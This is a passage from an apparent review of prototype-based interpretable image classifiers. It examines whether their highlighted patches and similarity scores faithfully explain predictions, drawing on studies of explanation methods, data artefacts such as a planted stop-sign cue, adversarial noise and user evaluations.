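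In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) made synthetic images more like real ones. They adjusted an image until its activations had the same distribution as those of real reference images, rather than maximising a unit's response. For an inner unit, the references were the patches that activated it most. CLIP identified the intended class of 66.6% of the images made for one network, compared with 12.9% for MACO and 69.1% for real photographs.

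In a study with 58 people, VITAL's images received higher ratings than those of other synthetic methods. In one task, participants judged how well an image matched real patches that activated the unit. This gave VITAL an advantage because it uses such patches to make its images. The study shows that the images are easier to recognise, but not that they explain a unit better than the patches do.

Real examples have weaknesses too. Which images activate a unit most strongly depends on the photographs researchers search, and Geirhos and colleagues note that a model's developer can manipulate these examples as well. A projected prototype avoids the first problem because its vector is fixed and used in the computation. But a user who sees only its source patch still has to guess which property matters. In Borowski and colleagues' second experiment, people were 73% accurate when they saw one strongly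 activating real image, and 91% accurate when they saw nine strongly and nine weakly activating ones. If this carries over to prototype networks, they should display several close matches and some poor ones beside each prototype.

### Replacing the classifier of a trained network

Finding real examples requires no retraining, so researchers have tried to give ordinary networks prototypes without retraining them. *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training* (Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues, 2023) presents KMEx, a method that keeps a trained network's encoder and replaces its classifier. KMEx clusters the embeddings of each class and uses the cluster centres as prototypes. It gives a new image the class of the nearest prototype and shows the user the training images closest to that prototype.

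The new classifier's accuracy was within 0.3 points of the original's on seven data sets. Each of its prototypes was the nearest one for some training images, whereas between 16% and 70% of the prototypes in a whole-image version of ProtoPNet were not the nearest for any.

The two classifiers can be equally accurate and still disagree on some images. If each is right on 90 of 100 images, they could disagree on as many as 20. Because KMEx produces a different model, Gautam and colleagues say that it is "not a post-hoc explainability method per se". *Post-hoc Self-explanation of CNNs* (2026) applies the same idea to individual locations before the averaging step, which gives similarity maps analogous to class activation maps.

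### EPIC

Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2025), in *EPIC*, found prototypes without changing the network's predictions. They treat each channel of the last feature map as a possible prototype. In an ordinary network a channel often responds to several unrelated things, so they mix the channels into new ones with an invertible matrix U and undo the mixing in the final layer:

new features: ẑ(u) = U z(u)

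new class weights: A′ = A U⁻¹

where A contains the original class weights. Suppose a bird's head gives the vector (2, 1) and its wing gives (1, 2), so both channels respond to both parts. With

U = (1/3) [[2, −1], [−1, 2]]

the head becomes (1, 0) and the wing becomes (0, 1). If the original weights for a class are (3, 1), the head has a value of 7 in the class activation map and the wing has a value of 5. The new weights are (7, 5), which give exactly the same values.

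EPIC splits a class activation map into several similarity maps. Row k of U acts as a prototype, and its dot product with the feature vector at each location gives the map for new channel k. Summing these maps, weighted by the new class weights, gives the original class activation map.

Training chooses U by maximising a quantity called purity. For each channel, EPIC finds the training images that activate it most and takes the vector p at the location with the highest activation. The purity of channel k is

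p_k / ‖p‖

Purity is 1 if no other channel is active at the same location. In the example, U raises the purity of the first channel at the head from 0.89 to 1. Training changes only U. Because this alters the channels, EPIC regularly repeats its search for the images that activate them most. To explain a prediction, EPIC selects the channels that contribute most to the class and shows five training images for each, with boxes around the active regions.

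EPIC's accuracy always equals the original network's, for example 80.8% for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, but this would be true of any invertible U, even a random one. If the example image contains just the head and the wing, the average vector is (1.5, 1.5) and the class score is 6. The original channels contribute 4.5 and 1.5 to this score, and the new ones contribute 3.5 and 2.5. Both pairs add up to 6, so identical predictions don't show that the new channels explain the score better. That depends on whether the new channels correspond to something people can recognise.

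The user studies give only modest support for this. Borycki and colleagues recruited 60 participants for each data set in each study. In the first study, people saw an explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. The table gives the percentage of correct and incorrect predictions that they identified:

| Method | ImageNet, correct | ImageNet, incorrect | Birds, correct | Birds, incorrect |
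|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | 63.7 | 44.7 | 61.1 | 29.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 70.8 | 44.8 | 72.4 | 32.8 |

On these figures, EPIC's pictures were no better than a heat map for this purpose, and both methods left people too trusting of wrong answers.

In the second study, participants saw explanations for the network's two highest-scoring classes and had to say which one it had chosen. They were right 56.8% of the time on ImageNet and 55.0% on birds. This is significantly better than guessing, but the figures were 59.3% and 64.7% for explanations from InfoDisent, a prototype model that retrains the final layers.

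### ProDG

EPIC needs access to training images, which a hospital may be unable to share. *ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement by generating the prototypes with FLUX, a model that produces images from text. It leaves both FLUX and the classifier unchanged.

For each channel, ProDG first finds the class name whose generated image has the highest purity. It then alternates between adjusting U to raise the purity of the generated images and adjusting the numerical representation of the text, while keeping U fixed, so that FLUX generates purer images. Two penalties keep this representation close to the class name and stop the images for a channel from all looking the same.

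ProDG restricts U to rotations, which preserve the angles between vectors. A rotation could not fully separate the head and wing in the example, because their vectors are 37° apart and two pure channels would have to be 90° apart.

This procedure is a form of feature visualisation with a generative model as the regulariser, but it maximises purity instead of activation. Purity does not depend on the vector's magnitude. A vector of (0.01, 0) has a purity of 1, while (10, 5) has a purity of 0.89, so a generated image can be a very pure example of a channel that it barely activates. EPIC avoids this problem by choosing the images with the strongest activation.

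Like any regulariser, the generator also influences what users see, a concern Görgün and colleagues raise about generative models in particular. If a classifier recognises a fish by the person holding it, ProDG might start from a generated picture of the fish alone, and the penalty for moving away from the class name would make the person harder to discover. Borycki and colleagues acknowledge that ProDG may fail if the generator cannot produce what the classifier detects, and that specialised fields would need their own generators. A hospital would still need a generator trained on medical images, although it could get one from elsewhere.

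In ProDG's user study, participants chose the better explanation 73% of the time on ImageNet. Borycki and colleagues compare this with 57% for EPIC and 59% for InfoDisent, but the tasks were different. ProDG's participants chose between pictures based on strongly activated classes and pictures based on random ones. The figures for the other two methods match those from the EPIC study, where participants had to distinguish between the network's two most likely classes, which is usually much harder.

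In a direct comparison, participants judged which method best explained an image. ProDG had the best average rank (1.85), followed by InfoDisent (1.95) and EPIC (2.20). The statistical test is described inconsistently, but most plausibly only the difference between ProDG and EPIC was significant. Participants saw only three examples from each data set, and their preferences are a measure of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

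### Whether post hoc and built-in explanations still differ

ProtoPNet's explanations count as built in because its similarity scores are part of the classification. EPIC's explanations could meet the same standard if a developer deployed the rewritten network, which gives the same answers as the original but computes them by adding up the new channels' contributions. Whether these contributions count as post hoc therefore depends only on which of the two equivalent networks is running. The rewriting works because EPIC and ProDG require a network that ends in pooling and a single linear layer, the same structure that makes class activation maps exact.

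In ProtoPNet, projection makes the stored vector equal to the embedding of the training patch on display. In EPIC, the stored vector is a row of U, and the pictures are examples that activate it strongly, so the match is only approximate. Purity measures how closely an example matches its channel, as the cosine between the example's vector and the direction in which only that channel is active.

KMEx differs from both because its prototypes determine its own predictions but not those of the original network. A bank cannot use KMEx to explain a loan decision already made by its existing model unless the two models give the same result for that case, and even then they may reach it in different ways. If the bank can still choose which model to use, KMEx offers a simpler final step with little loss of accuracy.

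## Does the highlighted patch show what the network compared?

ProtoPNet compares each prototype with 49 vectors computed from the photograph, not with patches of the photograph itself. To show a user which part of the image matched, the software has to assign pixels to each vector. The box it draws around those pixels can miss the ones that produced the match.

### From a grid of scores to a box

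To draw the box, the software enlarges the similarity map so that each location covers the 32 × 32 pixels at the same relative position, smooths the values in between, and selects the top 5%. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) point out in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* that Chen and colleagues did not justify this procedure, and that most later models use it without discussion.

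Nothing in ProtoPNet's computation determines where the box should go. The network takes the maximum similarity over all locations, so their order does not affect any score. If an extra step swapped the rows and columns of the feature map, every similarity and classification would stay the same, but a box in the upper right corner would move to the lower left. The box is in the right place only if the backbone preserves the layout of the photograph.

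Convolutional networks roughly preserve it, so the assumption is a reasonable first guess. But the smoothing turns 49 numbers into 50,176, and Carmichael and colleagues warn that non-experts will mistake the result for a measurement of each pixel. The box can also misrepresent the similarity map. Suppose one location in the top left corner has a similarity of 4.0, one in the bottom right has 3.9, and the rest are near zero. Pixels around both peaks pass the threshold, so the box covers most of the photograph, although only the 4.0 enters the class score. ProtoTree avoids this by setting every value except the highest to zero before enlarging the map.

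Neither model accounts for the receptive field. ProtoPNet's code calculates it but never uses the result, as Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) noticed in *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*. Later models such as ProtoPool and TesNet inherited this code.

### Possible and typical influence

Carmichael and colleagues calculated the average share of the image that can influence one location in the output of the backbones previously used for prototype networks. The smallest share was about 70%, in VGG-19, and in most of the others it was 100%. A box enclosing 5% of the pixels therefore leaves out most of the pixels that could have affected the score.

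Luo and colleagues found that most pixels in a unit's receptive field have very little influence on its output. Skip connections, which ResNets use throughout, make the effective receptive field even smaller. But in a 224 × 224 pixel photograph, a circular effective field 150 pixels across, like the one in their street-scene network, would cover 35% of the image, several times the highlighted area.

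Weak influences can also add up. If each of the 2,500 highlighted pixels has an influence of 1 and each of the other 47,676 has an influence of 0.02, the pixels outside the patch account for 28% of the total. Luo and colleagues measured influence by the gradient, mostly averaged over many inputs, and an average can hide a distant pixel that matters in a particular photograph. Neither the theoretical receptive field, which covers every pixel that could matter, nor the effective one, which covers those that usually do, identifies the pixels that mattered for a particular match. Researchers have to trace that match or change the image to find them.

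### Prototypical Relevance Propagation

Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021), in *This looks more like that*, replaced the enlarged map with a version of layer-wise relevance propagation. Their method, Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP), starts with one prototype's similarity score and assigns all of it to the location with the best match. It then divides the score among the channels of that location. Channel c receives a share in proportion to

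1 / ((z_c − p_c)² + ε)

where z is the location's vector, p is the prototype and ε is a small constant. If two channels have squared differences of 0.01 and 0.04, they receive about 80% and 20% of the score. From there, the usual propagation rules pass the relevance back through the backbone to the pixels.

Unlike enlargement, PRP takes the network's weights into account, but its rule for dividing the similarity among channels is debatable. A channel that matches perfectly adds nothing to the distance, so there is no natural way to decide how much of the similarity it produced. In the training image that a prototype comes from, every channel matches perfectly, and the rule gives them all equal shares, whether they are strongly or barely active.

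### Deleting the highlighted pixels

Xu-Darme and colleagues compared the methods with a deletion test. They blacked out the highest-ranked pixels, up to 2% of the image, and calculated

τ = similarity after deletion / original similarity

at the location of the original best match. Their deletion score is the average of τ over all steps, so a lower score is better, and 1 means that deleting the pixels had no effect. The formula in their paper shows this fraction upside down. The longer version, *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, prints it correctly.

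The table gives the scores for prototypes in their own training images, all with ResNet-50 backbones:

| Model and images | Enlarged map | SmoothGrad × input | PRP | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree, birds | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| ProtoTree, cars | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| ProtoPNet, cropped birds | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| ProtoPNet, cars | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.60 |

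For ProtoTree, the enlarged map was hardly better than a random one. It did much better for ProtoPNet on birds, probably because those photographs were cropped and the bird filled more of the image. PRP had the best score in every row except the one for a ProtoPNet with a VGG-19 backbone, where SmoothGrad slightly beat it (0.37 against 0.39).

The scores for ProtoTree and ProtoPNet are not comparable, because the two models convert distance to similarity differently. If deletion raises the squared distance from 0 to 0.01, ProtoPNet's similarity falls from 9.21 to 4.61, so τ is 0.5. ProtoTree's similarity, which Xu-Darme and colleagues give as exp(−d²), falls only from 1 to 0.99. This difference may also be why random deletion lowered ProtoPNet's similarity so much more than ProtoTree's.

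ProtoPNet and ProtoTree use different formulas to convert distance into similarity, which also complicates Xu-Darme and colleagues' estimate of the effective receptive field. With PRP, they found that removing 80% of the similarity took deleting less than 2% of the pixels in ProtoPNet but about 7% in ProtoTree, and they concluded that ProtoTree's effective receptive field is larger. However, an 80% drop requires a squared distance of only about 0.19 in ProtoPNet, compared with 1.6 in ProtoTree, so the formulas could explain much of the gap. The backbone matters too, since the figure was also about 7% for ProtoPNet with VGG-19.

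### Birds that seemed to be background

Misplaced boxes can make a sound model look biased. Xu-Darme and colleagues took the top 2% of pixels in each map and counted a prototype as background if less than 5% of that area lay on the bird. They classed 35.4% of ProtoTree's prototypes as background using the enlarged maps, but only 0.5%, a single prototype, using PRP. For the matching patches in new photographs, the figures were 51.9% and 0.5%.

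A map that always highlighted the bird would score perfectly on this measure, whatever the network used, so the main evidence for PRP is its deletion score. Xu-Darme and colleagues excluded guided back-propagation because of its results in Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test, but layer-wise relevance propagation, which PRP relies on, also does badly in that test. Repeating the count with a randomised backbone would show whether PRP favours birds regardless of what the network has learned. SmoothGrad gave 8.7% for the prototypes, which supports the view that the enlarged maps exaggerated the problem but leaves its true size uncertain.

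ProtoTree draws its patches from enlarged maps, so the earlier finding that a green leaf seemed to separate grey catbirds from black terns needs checking with another method.

### A shortcut that the boxes concealed

The opposite error, in which the maps fail to highlight a feature the network relies on, is more dangerous. Gautam and colleagues added a yellow square to every stop sign in a training set of traffic signs. The trained ProtoPNet recognised all the test stop signs with a square but only 6.5% of those without one. Judging by the enlarged maps, two of the ten stop-sign prototypes might have responded to part of the square, but none clearly focused on it.

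The other eight prototypes must also have carried information about the square. Removing those two seemed to solve most of the problem, because accuracy on signs with the square fell to 21.6%. But after Gautam and colleagues retrained the final layer with the remaining eight, accuracy on these signs rose to 88.8%, while accuracy on clean signs was only 38.2%.

They then simulated a deliberate attack by putting the square on 15% of the stop signs in the training set and labelling those signs as speed limits. The network now recognised only 1.0% of stop signs with a square. One speed-limit prototype appeared to be responsible, but removing it raised the figure only to 6.5%, and retraining the final layer reduced that to 2.5%. PRP maps showed that almost all the speed-limit prototypes responded to the square.

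The cue was spread over so many prototypes that Gautam and colleagues proposed cleaning the training data instead of removing prototypes. They treated the PRP maps of a class's ten prototypes as ten views of each image and used them to sort the images into two groups. The best method separated altered from clean images with 99.4% accuracy in the attack experiment. However, they knew in advance that there were two groups, which a developer looking for unknown artefacts would not know.

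### Changing the photograph outside the box

If a box contains everything that mattered for a match, changing the rest of the photograph should not affect the match. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) tested this on bird photographs in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*. For each photograph, they took the prototype with the highest similarity and drew a box around the top 10% of the enlarged map. They used the gradient to find small changes to the pixels outside the box that would lower the similarity as much as possible.

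They measured three effects. The location change is 1 minus the overlap of the old and new boxes, where the overlap is the area they share divided by the area they cover together. If a box 100 pixels wide shifts sideways by 14 pixels, the location change is about 25%. The activation change is the percentage by which the similarity falls, and the rank change is the number of prototypes of other classes that overtake the original one. The results with a ResNet-34 backbone were:

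| Model | Location change (%) | Activation change (%) | Rank change | Accuracy before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0 | 23.7 | 13.5 | 76.4 / 68.2 |
| TesNet | 16.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 81.6 / 75.8 |
| ProtoPool | 31.8 | 11.2 | 4.5 | 80.8 / 76.0 |
| ProtoTree | 27.7 | 6.5 | 12.7 | 82.5 / 70.4 |

Pixels outside the box affected every model. Comparing the models is harder, because the activation change depends on the similarity formula. A rise in squared distance from 0.019 to 0.052 lowers the similarity by about 24% in ProtoPNet but only 3% in ProtoTree. Rank changes depend on how many prototypes a model has. Accuracy is easier to compare, and ProtoTree's fell the most, by 12.1 points.

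TesNet measures how far a location's vector extends in the direction of a prototype, instead of the distance between them. Sacha and colleagues suspect this measure makes it more robust, because removing TesNet's special training terms made little difference.

These changes were designed to disrupt the activation as much as possible, so the results don't measure how much the surroundings contributed in the original photographs. They do show that a small effective receptive field doesn't guarantee that the activation depends only on the highlighted patch, because a search can combine many weak influences from outside it. Switching the backbone to VGG-16, which has a smaller receptive field, reduced the activation change in ProtoPNet from 23.7% to 7.0%.

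Schlinge and colleagues instead added random noise outside boxes drawn from PRP maps. PRP was most consistent with the behaviour of PIP-Net, whose prototypes overlap least. The location of the best match moved more in ProtoPNet, which suggests that PRP also misses part of the area that influences that model's prototypes.

### Training the network to ignore the surroundings

Sacha and colleagues also changed the training so that the existing boxes would become more accurate. During training, each image passes through the network twice, the second time with everything outside the most active area blacked out. An extra loss penalises any difference between the two similarity maps s and s̄:

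L = ‖s − s̄‖

In addition, they covered up to six random rectangles with grey or noise in half of the training images. The best combination for each model gave these results:

| Model | Location change (%) | Activation change (%) | Accuracy before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 8.5 | 1.7 | 76.5 / 74.0 |
| TesNet | 9.0 | 0.1 | 82.6 / 81.5 |
| ProtoPool | 30.0 | 8.4 | 81.2 / 77.4 |
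| ProtoTree | 20.7 | 1.7 | 82.9 / 78.0 |

ProtoPNet improved greatly without losing accuracy, but ProtoPool's boxes moved almost as much as before. The extra loss lengthens training by about 40% on average, while the random rectangles add almost no training time.

For birds, the rectangles may be enough. By themselves, they raised ProtoPNet's accuracy to 78.6%, and it was still 77.0% after the changes outside the box, although the boxes moved more than with the extra loss. On cars, however, the rectangles alone left the activation change at 28%, while adding the loss reduced it to 1.3%. The loss needs careful weighting, because the strongest setting lowered ProtoTree's accuracy on unmodified bird photographs by 10 points.

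### Limiting the receptive field

Carmichael and colleagues' own model, PixPNet, guarantees that no pixel outside the displayed region has any influence. It takes its feature map from a layer whose receptive fields cover only part of the image, calculates the exact receptive field of each location, and shows that region to the user. Its heat maps assign each pixel the highest similarity among the locations it can influence.

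The guarantee is most useful when the regions are small, but small regions cost accuracy. The figures are for full photographs of birds:

| Backbone and layer | Average receptive field (% of image) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-13, fourth pooling layer | 9.7 | 75.3 |
| VGG-16, fourth pooling layer | 15.7 | 76.4 |
| VGG-13, fifth pooling layer | 33.5 | 78.1 |
| VGG-16, fifth pooling layer | 52.5 | 79.8 |
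| VGG-19, fifth pooling layer | 70.4 | 80.1 |

Carmichael and colleagues describe PixPNet as the only model of its kind that truly localises to object parts, and say it does so without sacrificing accuracy. The table doesn't support both claims for the same version. A region that covers half the photograph will often contain the whole bird. Limiting the region to a tenth of the photograph lowers accuracy by about 5 points compared with the most accurate version in the table. With this smallest region, PixPNet is still about as accurate as the original ProtoPNet on full photographs.

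They also compared PixPNet's maps with PRP and enlargement by starting with random noise and restoring the highest-ranked pixels first. A score of 1 means the similarity recovers almost at once. The available PRP code supports only ResNets. With a ResNet-18, PixPNet's own maps scored 0.98, PRP 0.95 and enlarged maps 0.88. With a ResNet-50, the scores were 0.58, 0.34 and 0.42, so PRP did worse than enlargement. PixPNet compares vectors by cosine, whereas Gautam and colleagues designed PRP for squared distance, which may have put PRP at a disadvantage. Gautam and colleagues' version of this test, on a ProtoPNet with a ResNet-34, had favoured PRP.

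### Transformers and other recent designs

The argument from effective receptive fields applies to convolutional networks but not to transformers, which can mix information from the whole image in a single layer. Tomczyk and colleagues tested ProtoViT, a prototype model with a transformer backbone, whose explained regions cover 16% of the image on average. It classified 86.6% of cropped bird images correctly, but only 0.6% when it processed its explained regions in isolation.

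Much of that collapse came from the unfamiliar input and the small size of the regions. Retraining under the restriction raised accuracy to 19.9%, and larger regions, taken from Tomczyk and colleagues' model, raised it to 68.6%. That is still 18 points below the original accuracy, so ProtoViT's decisions depend partly on information outside the regions it displays.

*ProtoMask* (2025) uses segmentation masks to divide an image into several views, which the network processes separately. A prototype can then respond only to what is in a view, which limits the errors the saliency method can make when it draws the explanation. The design depends on the quality of the masks, because the network cannot use anything they leave out.

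Other recent papers still assume that the highlighted patch shows what the network compared. *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026) states that the location of the highest similarity "precisely localizes" the part in the image. In *OPAL* (2026), prototype channels compete for each location, and the paper calls the image patch at a channel's maximum the "exact evidence" for its contribution. The vector at that location is the exact evidence, since the classifier uses only this vector for that channel. But the backbone mixes information from surrounding pixels into the vector before the channels compete, so the competition does not make the patch exact evidence.

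### A post hoc display for a built-in explanation

Researchers developed prototype networks partly to avoid post hoc heat maps, but ProtoPNet still needs a post hoc method to show which pixels produced a match. The choice of method matters, since the same ProtoTree seemed to rely heavily on background when visualized with one method and hardly at all with another.

The post hoc method does have an easier task here than in an ordinary classifier. It explains a single similarity score, whose effect on the classification is known. Users can also test the explanation by blacking out everything outside the box and recalculating the score. In most models, the score might fall just because the blacked-out image is unfamiliar. Sacha and colleagues' extra loss trains the network on such images, so the test is more reliable for their models.

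## Does "similar" mean the same to the network as to a person?

A box in the right place tells a user which pixels to compare with the prototype. The user then has to assume that the network matched them because they look alike. But ProtoPNet's training never measures how alike two patches look, because its cluster and separation costs arrange the vectors by class label. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, set out what would have to be true for people to understand the explanation:

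two patches have a high similarity score ⇔ they look alike to a person

The network's measure of similarity can differ from a person's in two ways. The network may match patches that look unrelated, or it may give very different scores to patches that look the same, in which case the user can't see the reason for the difference. Researchers call this mismatch between closeness in the embedding space and visible resemblance the semantic gap.

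### Matching a head to a stomach

Hoffmann and colleagues tested the left-to-right claim by adding noise to bird photographs. They took a correctly classified photograph in which a head prototype matched the bird's head, and chose another location, such as the stomach. They then used the gradient to search for noise that maximised

(average similarity at the stomach) − (average similarity at the head)

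No colour value could change by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is too little for a person to notice. After 40 small steps, the network matched the head prototype to the stomach with a high score and still named the right species.

They repeated the attack on 200 photographs, using the five best-matching prototypes for each. At least one of the five moved to the new location in 99.5% of the photographs with a ResNet-18 backbone and 93.0% with a ResNet-34. The rate for a single prototype may be much lower, because if each moved in 60% of photographs, independently of the others, at least one of five would still move in 99%.

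The left-to-right claim is therefore false as a general rule. The experiment is much weaker evidence about ordinary photographs, because the noise came from a deliberate search. Misplaced boxes could also explain the result, since the noise may have strengthened the influence of distant head pixels instead of making the stomach resemble a head to the network.

Random noise is a better guide to ordinary use than adversarial noise, and it can also move a match. *OPAL* reports that ProtoPNet's stability on birds under random noise is 56.7%, where 100% would mean that the prototypes always stayed on the same body parts.

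The usual defence is adversarial training, which adds harmful noise to the training images. It reduced the attack's success rate to 34.0% with the ResNet-18 and 27.0% with the ResNet-34, but accuracy on clean photographs fell from 75.8% to 56.3% and from 79.6% to 58.8%, respectively.

The effect of adversarial training on accuracy may depend on the task. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) applied it to a version of ProtoPNet for sound recordings. The prototypes became more stable, and the classifier did better on recordings unlike its training data. Training against noise designed to change the classifier's output protected the prototypes better than training against noise designed to change the embedding.

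### Prototypes that depended on image compression

Hoffmann and colleagues tested the right-to-left claim with JPEG compression, which makes image files smaller by discarding fine detail. Before training, they chose 100 of the 200 bird species at random and compressed every photograph of those species to 20% quality, a change people can barely see.

When the trained networks received the uncompressed version of a test photograph, its similarity to the best-matching prototype fell sharply. The scores did not all shrink in proportion, so different prototypes now matched best. Accuracy fell too. The table also includes networks trained with the countermeasure, in which every training image had a 50% chance of being compressed, whatever its species:

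| Backbone | Half the species compressed: test images compressed the same way (%) | Half the species compressed: clean test images (%) | Random compression: test images compressed by species (%) | Random compression: clean test images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2 | 44.8 | 74.7 | 76.3 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1 | 46.1 | 76.6 | 77.7 |
| VGG-19 | 81.1 | 49.6 | 74.6 | 76.3 |

Removing the compression changed only half of the test photographs. If accuracy on the other half stayed at about 80%, the networks correctly classified only 9% to 18% of the changed photographs. The networks had used compression to narrow the choice to half of the species, which is a Clever Hans effect. An explanation that shows one bird's head next to another does not reveal this.

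The low scores were accurate because the networks did use the compression, but the picture led the viewer to credit the bird's head instead. The cue was also unusually strong, because it appeared in every photograph of half the species and in none of the others. A network trained on uniformly processed photographs might react far less to compression. But data sets often combine images from several sources, as with the COVID-19 scans, and Hoffmann and colleagues are most concerned about medical images, where a user is less likely to notice an odd match.

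Random compression made the scores much less erratic but did not solve the problem completely. It lowered accuracy by 5.5 to 6.5 points on test images compressed by species, but this overstates the loss, because the earlier networks could use the compression as a cue to the species. On clean photographs, the networks trained with random compression came within 2 points of Hoffmann and colleagues' ordinary networks, which were trained without the JPEG manipulation and had accuracies of 75.8%, 79.6% and 76.4%.

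### Classifying birds with pictures of cars

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, changed the prototypes instead of the photographs. They took ProtoViT models trained on birds and replaced the stored vectors with the embeddings of patches from other images. After some further training, the models had these accuracies on birds:

| Backbone | Original bird prototypes (%) | Prototypes from other bird species (%) | Car prototypes (%) |
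|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5 | 79.7 | 77.8 |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1 | 84.2 | 83.6 |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2 | 85.6 | 85.7 |

With car prototypes, the best model lost only 1.5 points. In one explanation, a bird's eye matched a car's headlight with a score of 3.23 out of 4. Other matches seemed to be based on colour, such as blue feathers matched with blue paintwork.

Similarities to 2,000 car patches can describe a bird's embedding well enough for the final layer to separate the species. A hiker can likewise work out her position on a map from her distances to any three landmarks that aren't in a line. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that the prototypes are meaningful.

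The experiment doesn't show that the original bird prototypes were meaningless. Baniecki and Biecek had full access to the models and altered them on purpose, and anyone who saw a headlight in an explanation would be suspicious. Prototypes from the wrong bird species would be much harder to spot. Baniecki and Biecek argue that people also look for resemblance when the prototypes are genuine, and so accept matches that have another cause. They conclude that prototype networks are "at most explainable, but uninterpretable". That goes further than their evidence, because the scores and weights still give the exact calculation. The car prototypes undermine the assumption that a prototype's picture shows why the network found a match.

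### A zero that counts towards the other digits

*Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks* (2025) reports a similar finding for whole images of handwritten digits. Its networks, like Li and colleagues' network, have a decoder. When the researchers fixed the prototypes at random values and trained the rest of the network, accuracy was about the same and the prototypes still decoded to sharp digits, because the encoder and decoder had adapted to the random vectors. A clear picture therefore shows what the decoder has learned to produce from a prototype, not that training chose the prototype for its meaning.

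The study's subtitle, *Can a 1 Look Like a 0?*, refers to a network that separates zeros (class 0) from all other digits (class 1). One of its four prototypes decoded into a clear 0, and the twelve test images closest to it were all zeros. But when the researchers converted the prototype's final weights into shares for the two classes, 66% went to "other digits". The network still classified 99.83% of images correctly, because the prediction depends on all four prototypes.

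This fault differs from the one in the stomach experiment. The prototype resembles a 0 both by the network's measure and to a person, and only its weight is surprising. Showing the weights next to the pictures would reveal the problem, whereas no label on a head prototype would warn a user that faint noise can make it match the stomach instead.

### Colour, shape or texture

Even a sound match can be ambiguous. If a network matches a pelican's beak to another pelican's beak, it may be responding to the orange colour, the long shape or the white neck behind it. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, measured this by changing one property of the photograph at a time. They shifted the hue, reduced the saturation or contrast, bent the shapes with a wave-like distortion, or smoothed away the texture.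 The importance of a property for one match is

importance = similarity before the change − similarity after it

measured at the same location both times. To describe a prototype in general, they averaged this difference over all training photographs, weighted by the original similarity. Suppose one photograph has a similarity of 4 and loses 2 when its hue changes, and another, without the relevant part, has a similarity of 1 and loses nothing. The weighted average is (4 × 2 + 1 × 0)/5 = 1.6. A plain average would be 1, because the second photograph would count as evidence that hue doesn't matter.

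In a ProtoPNet trained on birds, the importance scores sometimes differed from what a person would guess. Hue mattered most for a prototype showing red webbed feet, although a person would probably guess webbing. The closest photographs from other species showed red feet of other shapes. For another prototype, which showed a red eye, hue had little importance, and the closest matches had light and dark stripes around the eye. Nauta and colleagues also found 93 pairs of prototypes from the same species with nearly equal vectors. Most pairs had similar importance scores, but a few differed clearly, so two patches that look alike can still stand for different properties.

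The scores depend on how strongly each property is changed. Nauta and colleagues chose strengths that moved the embeddings by the same distance on average. This makes the scores for one prototype easier to compare, but it hides whether the network generally reacts more to one property than another. Changing one property can also alter another, as when smoothing the texture blurs the shape. As a check, Nauta and colleagues compared the scores from training and test photographs and reported no significant difference, but the tiny p-values they give would normally indicate one.

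Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *LucidPPN* that a user who learns from a score that colour is important still doesn't know which colour. In their network, one branch receives a greyscale image and detects shape and texture, while the other processes each cell of a coarse colour image separately, so it can use only colour. The network multiplies the two branches' similarity maps. If a head matches a prototype's shape at 0.9 but its colour at 0.2, the combined similarity is 0.18, and the user can see that the mismatch is in colour.

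This separation is more reliable than a score computed afterwards, because the greyscale branch cannot detect hue. But it still receives brightness, so the difference between a black bird and a white one can affect both branches. In Pach and colleagues' user study, participants identified the correct class more accurately with these explanations than with PIP-Net's.

### PIP-Net

*PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known attempt to close the semantic gap through training. It traces the gap to the assumption that images of one class share the same parts. In the paper's cartoon example, two children are happy if the picture contains a sun or a dog. A network that has to find something common to all the happy pictures may learn one prototype for both suns and dogs. It would classify the pictures perfectly, but people would not consider a sun similar to a dog.

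PIP-Net therefore begins its prototype training without class labels. At each location of the feature map, a softmax turns the vector z into shares that add up to 1, one share per prototype. The network processes two altered versions of each photograph, with changes that a person would ignore, and minimises the average over all locations of

−log(z′ · z″)

where z′ and z″ are the shares for the same patch in the two versions. With two prototypes and shares of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2), the dot product is 0.74 and the loss is 0.30. If both versions have (0.5, 0.5), they agree perfectly but the loss is 0.69. It reaches zero only when both assign the patch entirely to the same prototype.

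The network could also bring the first loss to zero by assigning every patch in every image to one prototype. A second loss prevents this by penalising any prototype that is absent from a whole batch of images. Training with class labels begins only after the network has trained on these two losses, and both stay in place.

The network finds the highest share of each prototype anywhere in the image. The final layer multiplies each of these shares by a weight that cannot be negative, then adds up the results for each class. For example, a class with shares of 0.9 and 1.0 and weights of 5 and 3 scores 7.5. Training pushes most weights to zero. With a ConvNeXt backbone, PIP-Net classified 84.3% of birds correctly, and the predicted species had about four relevant prototypes per image.

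To test whether the prototypes had a consistent meaning, Nauta and colleagues took the ten image patches that activated each one most and measured purity, the share of patches that contained the same body part:

| Model | Backbone | Purity |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | ResNet | 0.44 |
| ProtoPool | ResNet | 0.35 |
| ProtoTree | ResNet | 0.13 |
| PIP-Net, before training with labels | ResNet | 0.29 |
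| PIP-Net | ResNet | 0.63 |
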